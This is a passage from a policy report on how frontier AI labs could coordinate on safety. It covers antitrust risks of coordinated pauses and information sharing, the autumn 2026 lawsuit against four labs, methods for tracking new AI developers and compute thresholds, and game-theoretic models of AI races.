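The European Union's equivalent, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, specifically mentions agreements that limit technical development. But it has no exact counterpart to per se illegality, because companies can in principle defend any agreement by showing that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. EU rules also treat joint research favourably when partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Labs that sell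 in both the US and the EU have to satisfy both systems, so an American waiver would not protect them in Europe.

### Four versions of a coordinated pause

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for developers to stop work when tests show that a model is dangerous. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, pauses work on similar models and does not publish related research.
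3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause in the same way.
4. During the pause, developers study the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds.

The main legal risk comes from competitors also stopping work in response to one company's test result. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the pausing scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

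Under voluntary pausing, labs promise nothing, and only public pressure encourages them to stop. Felstead sees little legal risk in this because there is no agreement. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. Another lab could read about such a pause and follow, as long as it decided independently. But a lab that pauses alone may lose ground to rivals that carry on, as in the payoff table at the start.

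Under a pausing agreement, all the labs would sign a contract to have a third party test their models, tell each other about failures and pause together. The contract would work by assuring each lab that the others will not take its customers while it pauses, but antitrust law exists largely to prevent such assurances. Felstead considers the legal risk considerable, because competitors would be agreeing to restrict research, development and supply.

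Labs could instead sign separate contracts with a shared auditor. The auditor would test every lab's models, and each lab would promise to pause when notified that any of them had failed. No lab would sign anything with a competitor, but Felstead warns that the arrangement could still work like a joint limit on output. The labs would have a better argument for being judged under the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and used objective tests, with no discretion. They could reduce the risk further if each promised to pause only when its own model failed. That would resemble ordinary product certification, but rivals with similar models would not have to pause.

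Labs would be safest if a law or regulation required them to pause, since obeying it would not violate antitrust law. A legal requirement could also bind developers that would never sign a contract. But a government would have to be willing to act, and would have to define the dangerous abilities clearly enough for developers to know when to stop.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

The same analysis applies to the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The clause was still in the Charter when Felstead analysed it in 2025. Altman left it out of his 2026 principles, so it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by it.

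If OpenAI simply stopped competing, its decision would resemble a voluntary pause and probably would not count as an agreement. Assisting the other project, however, would presumably require that project's consent, and the Charter says that OpenAI would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". A court might see a signed agreement as a company withdrawing its product in concert with a competitor. Felstead concludes only that the clause could raise antitrust issues, since the outcome would depend on details that the Charter leaves open, such as what counts as a "value-aligned" project and who would judge how close one was to AGI.

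OpenAI could lower the risk by separating the two parts of the promise: deciding on its own to stop competing, and then sharing safety research under a contract that leaves it free to compete again. But this would make the promise less useful, because the other project could slow down more safely if it knew OpenAI would not return. A government order or a specific legal exemption would protect both parts.

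### Ranking five exchanges by risk

Labs can share a lot of safety information without promising to slow down. But Felstead notes that sharing sensitive commercial information can help companies coordinate without a formal agreement. The table applies this reasoning to five exchanges, starting with the safest. The ranking is a judgement rather than settled law.

| Rank | What the labs exchange | Main reason for the rank |
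|---|---|---|
| 1 | A jailbreak | It helps the recipient fix a flaw and reveals little about the sender's business |
| 2 | A list of abusive accounts | It helps stop attacks, but it concerns customers and could lead labs to exclude someone together |
| 3 | A danger score for an unreleased model | It shows how capable a future product is |
| 4 | A release date | It reveals a commercial plan, and a rival can respond by competing less hard |
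| 5 | An agreed pause | The agreement itself limits output |

Sharing a jailbreak carries the least legal risk of the five because it resembles the technical warnings that companies have long exchanged in cybersecurity. The risk would rise if the labs attached a commercial condition, such as a promise that none would release a new model until all had fixed the flaw.

The legal risk of sharing a list of abusive accounts depends largely on what the recipients do with it. Each lab can check the evidence and decide for itself whether to block an account. But if they all promise to ban everyone on the list, they are jointly refusing to serve those customers, some of whom may be innocent. Lists of suspected distillers are particularly sensitive because the people behind the accounts may work for a competing developer.

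A danger score is hard to separate from commercial information. If a lab reports that an unreleased model completes 80% of a difficult set of hacking tasks, rivals learn that it is probably also good at ordinary programming. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers "capabilities of concern", so its members may face this problem regularly. An intermediary could report only that a model had crossed a set threshold, without giving the score or naming the lab. Recipients could restrict the report to safety staff who have no say in prices or releases. These precautions would make the warning less informative, but other labs would still know which ability to test for.

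Sharing a release date carries more risk. If Lab A learns that Lab B will not release its next model until September, A can use the extra months for safety tests, but it can also leave customers with the old model for longer or keep its prices high. If B wants to prepare defenders for a model with new hacking abilities, it could give the date to a government agency and software makers instead of its rivals.

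An agreed pause ranks last because the labs would be agreeing to restrict their products, not just learning something that might influence their decisions. Adding safety research to the agreement would strengthen their argument for being judged under the rule of reason, but they would still have to show that the research required the pause.

### What existing protections cover

The four main protections cover technical cooperation much better than decisions about the pace of development.

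| Protection | What it covers | Effect on private lawsuits | Does it protect an agreed pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' cybersecurity statement, 2014 | Technical information about cyber threats | Courts may take it into account | No |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 | Exchange of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures | Exempts the exchange from antitrust law | No |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act, 1993 | Joint research and testing, and some work on standards | Ensures the rule of reason and can limit damages | Probably not |
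| Business review letter | The conduct the companies describe in their request | Courts may take it into account | Only from the Justice Department, and only if it says it does not intend to sue |

In the 2014 statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq, the statement covers technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans. Sharing details of a jailbreak therefore fits the statement much better than sharing a release date. But the statement describes only how the agencies intend to enforce the law, so a private plaintiff can still sue.

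The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act gives stronger protection because it contains a true exemption from competition law. Under the act, companies may exchange a threat indicator or a defensive measure if this helps prevent, investigate or reduce a threat to an information system or its data. A prompt that turns a model against a company's network has a good chance of qualifying, but information about a danger to people rather than computers probably would not. The protection will lapse in December 2026 unless Congress extends the law again.

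The Law Reform Institute has drafted an exemption from competition law that would cover information and assistance relating to "frontier model risk". The Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports the draft because companies may need to share information about dangerous models immediately, as they may with cyberattacks. The exemption should set clear limits on "assistance", though, because a lab might otherwise argue that staying out of a rival's market counts as help with safety.

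The National Cooperative Research and Production Act suits joint research better. It protects contracts for joint experiments, testing and the exchange of research information by requiring courts to judge them by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple that amount.

That limit can make a large difference. Suppose customers claim that a joint testing project delayed better models and cost each of 10 million subscribers $1 a month for a year. Their total loss would be $120 million, and triple damages would be $360 million. A lab that put its chance of losing at 5% would face an expected cost of $18 million without the limit and $6 million with it. Either sum might deter a lab from a project that mostly benefits others.

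The 1993 act protects exchanges of information about costs, prices or marketing only if the research reasonably requires them. It also excludes agreements that restrict how a participant markets or provides its products, so it may not cover a development pause. Felstead suggests amending the act to cover pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and follow a transparent process that others can review. This would be narrower than a general exemption, but someone would still have to decide whether the danger justified the pause.

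Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before they carry out a plan. The department can say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will sue, or decline to state its intentions. It relaunched the programme on 8 July 2026 with an "open invitation" to companies. But on 5 August it withdrew a letter it had issued to Institutional Shareholder Services in 1987, according to *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* (Lent and Schwartz, 2026). A favourable letter describes only the department's present intentions and does not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

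Labs lost another source of guidance in December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their general 2000 guidelines for cooperation between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for agreements that were very unlikely to do harm, such as cooperation between companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. Joint research could also qualify if at least three other independent research efforts were close substitutes for it. Felstead doubts these zones would have helped the leading labs, but thinks new guidelines could include one designed for safety research.

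### The dispute of autumn 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, brought the issue to wider attention on 12 September 2026 with his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on development. For example, a model that reached a certain level of hacking ability would have to pass specified safety checks before development continued. Holland & Knight reports that Amodei also suggested limiting the computing power used for training, how labs structure training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.

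Amodei acknowledged that some of this would need government support. He wrote that the government could mediate the discussions or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said labs did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work.

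A waiver that let labs talk to each other would not necessarily protect any limits they agreed on, and one that did would be much broader. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Critics of that request were therefore objecting to more than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

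Current and former officials were generally sceptical. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies might use both to keep out competitors. His objection applies better to costly safety checks, which a small developer might struggle to afford, than to a pause that binds only the leading labs. Such a pause would give newcomers time to catch up.

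Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products. Such laws can deter careless companies, but a lawsuit after a catastrophe comes too late for its victims. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needed no exemption because antitrust law did not prohibit it. His argument works well for exchanges of jailbreaks, but it does not help a lab that fears losing customers if it pauses alone.

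Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general, also thought that labs could coordinate on safety under existing law, and he offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. Mondaq reports that the Justice Department was considering new guidance. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that Woodward had taken over direct oversight of the Antitrust Division in late June. On 21 July President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Labs that rely on Woodward's assurances cannot be certain that his successor will agree.

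#### The lawsuit against four labs

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, also known as xAI) in federal court in California. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their lawyers want to represent other subscribers across the US. The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei.

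The plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they also accept labs asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. This weakens one piece of their evidence, a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs described the pressure not to slow down alone and asked governments to support a global effort. A joint request for government action does not show that the companies had made a private deal.

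The statements of 12 September give the plaintiffs more evidence, but agreeing with an essay does not commit a lab to following it. Altman wrote that OpenAI agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". His specific commitment was to bring in independent evaluators, which does not by itself delay any product. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if they found private messages in which one lab promised to delay a model because another had done so. They would also have to show how the alleged agreement harmed subscribers.

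SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let the company split off. The ruling did not settle whether the four companies had made an illegal agreement.

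#### The panel of 17 November

On 17 November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business association, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which presents a panel of antitrust experts' views on whether competing AI companies need special protection if they slow down or coordinate releases for safety. Most of the panel opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. The Chamber did not name the respondents or give vote totals, so the results are informed opinions rather than a representative survey.

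One expert warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another believed that a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing law. A third preferred pre-release regulation to private coordination, arguing that the major developers had already shown that they lacked the right incentives.

The panel disagreed on whether a court may weigh safety against lost competition. One respondent thought the engineers' case arguably ruled this out, and that accepting safety as a justification would encourage companies to bring other social goals into antitrust cases. This respondent still wanted guidance, which agencies can change more easily than Congress can change a law. Guidance can clarify how agencies treat joint tests or warnings, but courts may still refuse to recognise safety as a defence.

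By then, the Justice Department had apparently not issued the guidance it was considering. Several panellists suggested business review letters, which labs could already request. One stressed that the replies would have to be prompt, since a model might be obsolete before the department finished its analysis.

### Whether the law or the labs' reluctance is the larger obstacle

For most kinds of safety cooperation, the labs' own reluctance seems to be a bigger obstacle than antitrust law. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and the Frontier Model Forum's members agreed to share information about threats, without a special exemption for AI. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room to work together than the debate over a waiver suggests. Antitrust law does not prevent a lab from publishing a safety method or disclosing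 its own accidents, yet labs have kept safety research internal and disclosed some accidents months late.

The law could still discourage labs that want to cooperate. Antitrust agencies do not investigate every contact between competitors, but Felstead notes that this does little to reassure a lab in a legal grey area. The most convincing example is the labs' limited exchange of information about distillation. They had a strong commercial reason to share information about copied models, so reluctance alone does not explain the limits. Bloomberg's unnamed sources blamed legal uncertainty, but the companies may have had other reasons.

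If the main problem is uncertainty about the law, labs can ask the US Department of Justice for a business review of a specific information exchange. Felstead wrote in 2025 that they had not yet done so, perhaps because the department might refuse to state its intentions and leave them more worried than before. A request about sharing warnings of dangerous abilities in unreleased models would be a good test, because those warnings are useful for safety but reveal something about future products. If the department approved the plan and the labs still did not share the warnings, competition law would be a less convincing explanation for the lack of sharing.

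The law is a much larger obstacle to an agreed pause. Labs may want a binding agreement because none of them wants to stop alone, but such an agreement carries the greatest antitrust risk. An antitrust exemption would not be enough, because the labs would also have to trust each other and check that everyone had paused. The safest route under antitrust law is to ask governments to require the pause, and even the subscribers suing the labs say they do not object to that.

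## Finding and tracking new developers

A pause or a shared safety rule binds only the developers that the others know about. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*, 2026). A pause on that condition requires someone to know who the competitors are, including those that have not released anything yet.

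### Two surveys of AGI projects

In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to list every active project aiming to build AGI. He went through 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of a specialist journal, seven years of conference papers and two online lists, and searched Google and Google Scholar. He found 45 projects in 30 countries, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the think tank that published the survey.

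Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the exercise between June and September 2020 for their *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They also used suggestions from readers and searched Crunchbase, a database of start-ups, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This time they found 72 projects in 37 countries.

Most of the increase came from better searching. Using the wider search, Fitzgerald and colleagues found that at least 70 projects in 36 countries had been active in 2017. With only the old methods, they would have found 46 projects in 2020, one more than Baum had.

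Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a project if it said it was building AGI or worked on something that others would call AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence. It also needed a visible update, such as a paper or a blog post, within the previous three years. They left out teams that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's leading models, unless those teams explicitly aimed for AGI, because there were too many to examine individually. Another 39 projects, including a program that played checkers, claimed an interest in AGI but showed little sign of working on it.

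About 53 of the 72 projects had roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Four were large: DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne.

The survey also recorded what each project had said or done in public about AGI safety.

| Engagement with safety | What it means | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Has dedicated work on AGI safety | 18 |
| Moderate | Acknowledges the problem but has no dedicated work | 12 |
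| Dismissive | Argues that the concerns are wrong | 4 |
| Unspecified | Has said too little in public to tell | 38 |

Only a quarter of the projects were active on safety. This measure is rough, because a team that kept its safety work private would count as unspecified, and a project that counted as active might still do poor safety work.

#### Which later leaders the surveys caught

The 2020 list had good coverage of American and British companies that already took AGI seriously. It included projects from four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members: Google (through DeepMind), Meta (then Facebook), Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the other two, Anthropic did not exist yet, and Fitzgerald and colleagues looked carefully for an AGI project at Amazon but found none. They also left out Google Brain because it focused on narrower AI, although its researchers had helped invent the transformer, the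 design behind modern language models. Google later merged Google Brain with DeepMind.

The list was a much worse guide to China. It includes none of the six Chinese developers that American agencies accused of distillation in September 2026. Four started after the survey. The other two are Alibaba, where Fitzgerald and colleagues looked for an AGI project and found none, and Zhipu (now Z.AI), which started in Beijing in 2019. The researchers searched only in English, which may have made Zhipu harder to find. Baum had noticed in 2017 that China's projects were all small, but some belonged to large organisations that could expand them quickly.

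A company's stated ambition is a poor guide to whether it should be tracked. A team can build the relevant technology for years while describing it as ordinary machine learning, and a rich company with no AGI project can start one in a few months.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also identified six projects, about 9% of the 70, that were active when Baum first looked in 2017 but had no public presence until later. They suggest a similar number might have been missed in 2020. The true figure could be higher, because neither survey would include a project that never went public.

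### Six signals, from earliest to latest

A new company can release a competitive model within two years, so a survey every three years is too slow. Researchers now watch for traces that developers leave as they grow. The main public source is Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, chips and data centres.

The first sign of a new developer is usually people changing jobs. Journalists report when a well-known researcher leaves a lab, and LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements show who is joining a new team. Nobody keeps an official list. Tracking job changes works well for finding start-ups with famous founders, but it easily misses teams inside existing companies, since a company can move 50 engineers to a new project without founding a new firm or announcing anything.

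Funding can also help identify new developers. Start-ups often announce large investments, Crunchbase collects the announcements, and American companies that sell shares privately generally have to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission within 15 days. Levin and Maas (2020) say in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that a sudden jump in funding suggests a lab has found a productive way to spend the money. They also consider it informative when a government abruptly makes its AI research policy more nationalistic or puts money into opaque partnerships with companies.

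Levin and Maas's estimate of what a jump in spending would look like is out of date. They expected a crash programme for AGI to cost about as much, relative to the economy, as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks. For the United States, that was roughly $80 billion a year, which they thought only a few wealthy states could afford. In January 2025, Microsoft said it was on track to spend about that much on AI data centres in one financial year. Funding also fails as a signal when a profitable company pays for the work itself, because it has no investment round to announce.

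Chip makers and cloud providers learn of large orders before the public does. Epoch uses financial reports and company announcements to estimate who owns how many chips. But a developer that rents modest amounts of computing from several providers may not stand out to any of them. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips for about two months. A large cloud provider could rent out that many chips without noticing anything unusual.

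Data centres are harder to overlook because they take months to build and use a lot of electricity. Epoch tracks the largest sites using satellite images, building permits and company statements. But satellite images do not show who is using the chips inside a building, and tracking the largest sites can miss smaller clusters. The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 would have needed only about 3 megawatts, including cooling, while the largest AI sites use hundreds.

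Training computation is a more direct measure of what a developer is attempting. Epoch estimates it for hundreds of models from a model's size and training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. When a developer publishes none of these numbers, Epoch has to guess from the model's performance.

Published models are the easiest signal of a new developer to collect, since anyone can test them, but they are the last to appear. Tracking only published models also misses those that a company uses internally. A new developer may be overlooked even after its model is public if it publishes in a language or on a website that few foreign researchers follow.

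### What developers must tell governments

The law can provide information that public sources cannot. Most of the relevant rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. This computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as one multiplication.

| Rule | Threshold | What it tells the government | Status in December 2026 |
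|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Incidents and, from large developers, summaries of risk assessments | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Developers must register | Registration since November 2026, other duties from 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |

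The EU can receive notice earliest. The two weeks start when a model passes the threshold or when the developer learns that it will, so a company planning a large training run should notify the Commission before the run ends. A model that passes the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, though the developer can contest this. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it judges the model to be just as capable.

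California's law doesn't require developers to notify the state when they start training a model large enough for the law to cover. The state may first hear of a new developer when the company publishes a model or reports an accident. New York's register fills part of this gap. If a register applied only to companies above a revenue limit, as California's duty to send risk summaries does, it would still miss a company that has a powerful model and no customers.

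The revoked federal order was the only one of the four to cover hardware as well as models. Companies had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. At 40% efficiency, a cluster at that threshold would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so officials would have known about the cluster before anyone used it to train a reportable model.

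All these rules depend on developers to count correctly and report themselves. A new company may not know that a foreign law applies to it, and a developer that does not offer its model in the EU does not have to notify the Commission.

### Estimating a model's training computation

Outsiders can check whether a developer should have come forward with a simple formula:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

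A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to learn from the error.

According to DeepSeek's technical report, V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

V3 is therefore at about a third of the EU's computation threshold and 3% of the threshold in California and New York. None of the rules in the table would have required DeepSeek to report V3 based on computation alone.

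V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only a small part of them for any one token. It would be easy to put the total into the formula, get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model was well above the EU's threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, released five months earlier, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, so the total is the right number to use. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold but less than half of California's.

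The formula also leaves out some computation, such as the model's many attempts at each problem during reinforcement learning. Developers rarely say how much computing power these attempts take.

#### Why the thresholds are getting weaker

Training methods improve, so a fixed compute threshold misses increasingly capable models over time. Researchers at Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take only 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A new developer could then match a model that California regulates now while staying just below even the EU's lower threshold.

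Distillation weakens the thresholds faster. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and trains it on a million answers from a stronger model, each 5,000 tokens long. The company's own training takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 5,000 times less than the EU's threshold. The alleged campaigns against Claude collected far more than a million answers. The trained model will not match the stronger one in everything, but it can gain specific skills, such as coding, with very little compute.

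The European Commission's guidelines partly cover this case. A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the original developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The company in the example would use far less than that. To catch it, regulators would have to test what models can do, and use computation only to decide which ones to test first.

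### Three start-ups and DeepSeek

The signals would have worked very differently for three companies founded since 2024 and for DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight developer that started in 2023.

| Developer | Founders | First very large funding | First product or model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two others | $1 billion, September 2024 | None planned before superintelligence |
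| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, and colleagues | About $2 billion, July 2025 | A service for adapting open-weight models, October 2025 |
| Reflection AI, 2024 | Two former DeepMind researchers | $2 billion, October 2025 | A tool for understanding software, July 2025 |
| DeepSeek, 2023 | Liang Wenfeng, founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer | None at first, since High-Flyer paid | A coding model, November 2023 |

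The press covered Safe Superintelligence on the day it was announced, and in April 2025 Google said it was supplying the company with chips. The later signals may never appear, because the founders said they would release nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. Outsiders have no numbers to put into the formula unless the company publishes a model. The company also stays below California's revenue limit while it has no sales, and it has nothing to notify the European Commission about while it has no model on the European market.

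Thinking Machines Lab was equally visible from the start, but a tracker could have learned little about its plans from its first product, a service that helps customers adapt models that other companies trained. Adapting a model takes far less computation than training a new one. Trackers also have to revisit their lists because companies' plans can change. Reflection AI began with tools for programmers. It did not announce that it would build frontier open-weight models until October 2025, when it also announced its $2 billion in funding.

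DeepSeek produced hardly any of the early signals. Its founder was known for finance, it had no investors to announce, and its parent had bought thousands of AI chips for its trading business before DeepSeek existed. But it published models and detailed technical reports from November 2023, so a tracker who read Chinese developers' papers could have followed its whole rise. Much of the world noticed only 14 months later, in January 2025, after its R1 model had shown strong reasoning at a low price.

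Open-weight models also give newcomers a better starting point. Epoch estimated in 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A company that downloads one can start from that level without the chips, data centre or large training run that would have made it detectable. But Epoch can only compare public models. If a leading lab uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, open models are about six months behind the lab's best internal model.

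The lag may also limit how long the leading labs can withhold a dangerous ability by agreement. Unless open-weight developers also agree, anyone may be able to download a model with that ability within a few months.

### A model of the race

A well-known model suggests that tracking developers could make a race between them more dangerous. In the model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so cutting safety makes a team faster. The winner's AI works well with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

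Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e* to it, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

#### How the leader chooses its safety level

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. To overtake, the second team has to set its safety level *Δ* below the leader's. It would then succeed with probability *s* − *Δ*. If it stays behind, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as

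*s* − *Δ* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e*, the highest safety level that does not tempt its rival. If its lead is at least *e*, it chooses full safety. When enmity is 1, a lead of 0.8 gives a 20% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.2 gives an 80% chance. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level the leader can choose with the same lead, up to the maximum of 1.

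#### Why more teams and more knowledge raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. The table applies their formulas to a race with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 3, in which differences in capability can be up to three times as large as the advantage a team gets from abandoning safety entirely.

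| What teams know | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
| Only their own | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 54% |

More teams raise the risk because the leader is likely to be less far ahead. The average gap between the top two of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so in this example it falls from 1 with two teams to 0.5 with five.

Knowledge about capability raises the risk because teams can tell when cutting safety would benefit them. Two teams without that knowledge have little to gain from a small cut, since one is probably far ahead anyway. Once they can see that they are close, the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

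There are exceptions. Adding teams can lower the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. When enmity and the importance of capability are both low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's capability than only their own, though they are still safest knowing nobody's.

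### Whether monitoring makes the race worse

The risk in the model applies most directly to public rankings of who is ahead, but it may also apply to the discovery of new developers. In the example above, teams that know nobody's capability take full precautions if they believe there are three competitors, but cut their safety level to 0.6 if they learn there are five. Announcing two previously unknown developers could therefore do harm even if nobody learned how capable they were.

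However, the teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other over time. The model also covers only what teams know about capability, whereas much of the case for monitoring is about knowing what other labs are doing. For example, a lab that wants to stop needs to know whether its rivals have stopped too.

Fudenberg and Koh study that situation. Two firms keep improving their technology, and each improvement raises both profits and the risk of a disaster that ends the industry. Each firm would eventually like to stop if its rival does too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the added risk of disaster from a little more progress equals the percentage by which that progress would raise its profit if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too.

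The result changes when each firm is slow to learn what the other is doing. If detection is poor enough, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If detection is fairly good, they stop, but later than they should, because each would like the other to stop first. Under some technical conditions, the upper limit on the average overshoot is proportional to the average delay in detection, so halving the delay roughly halves that limit.

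Fast detection is not always enough. In another version of the model, each firm suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, the firms race until disaster however good the monitoring is. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can do harm at first, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop. Better monitoring helps again once detection is fast enough.

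Others can judge an established lab by its record, but a company founded last year has no such record. Knowing that the new company exists may lower an established lab's trust unless the lab also learns something about the company's conduct.

Evidence from real people is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player forward one and a half steps and paid more, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

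The researchers had predicted that a higher risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. In a later, unplanned analysis, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind rather than ahead.

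That pattern supports part of the race model, since players with a lead took fewer risks. It also suggests that what developers learn about a rival matters, because they may copy its caution or its corner-cutting. But all the players could see their opponent's moves, so the experiment did not test whether hiding them would have helped. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a failure at an AI company could harm people who never joined the race.

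*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models rival countries, finds that certainty about the capability needed for superintelligence might encourage a confident leader to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing tends to promote secrecy, which makes a proper public debate about the risks harder. If so, monitoring becomes harder when it is most needed, so it is better to set up registers before a race intensifies.

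The effects of sharing information depend largely on who receives it. The race model concerns what competitors know, and competitors learn nothing from a confidential notice to the European Commission or New York. Governments could use such notices to contact new developers early, and publish only how many developers are registered and whether each has met its safety duties. They should keep detailed capability scores for unreleased models confidential.

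Epoch's public tracking is likely to do more to inform regulators and safety groups than to intensify competition between labs. Rival labs can read the data too, but the leading ones probably know most of it already, because they compete for the same researchers, chips and customers and test each other's models on the day of release. Regulators and safety groups have fewer ways to get this information.

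## Bringing new developers under common rules

After finding a new developer, a lab or government still has to get that developer to accept common rules. The newcomer usually wants to catch up quickly and has few people to spare for safety paperwork, so it will ask what it gets in return.

### Ways to recruit a newcomer

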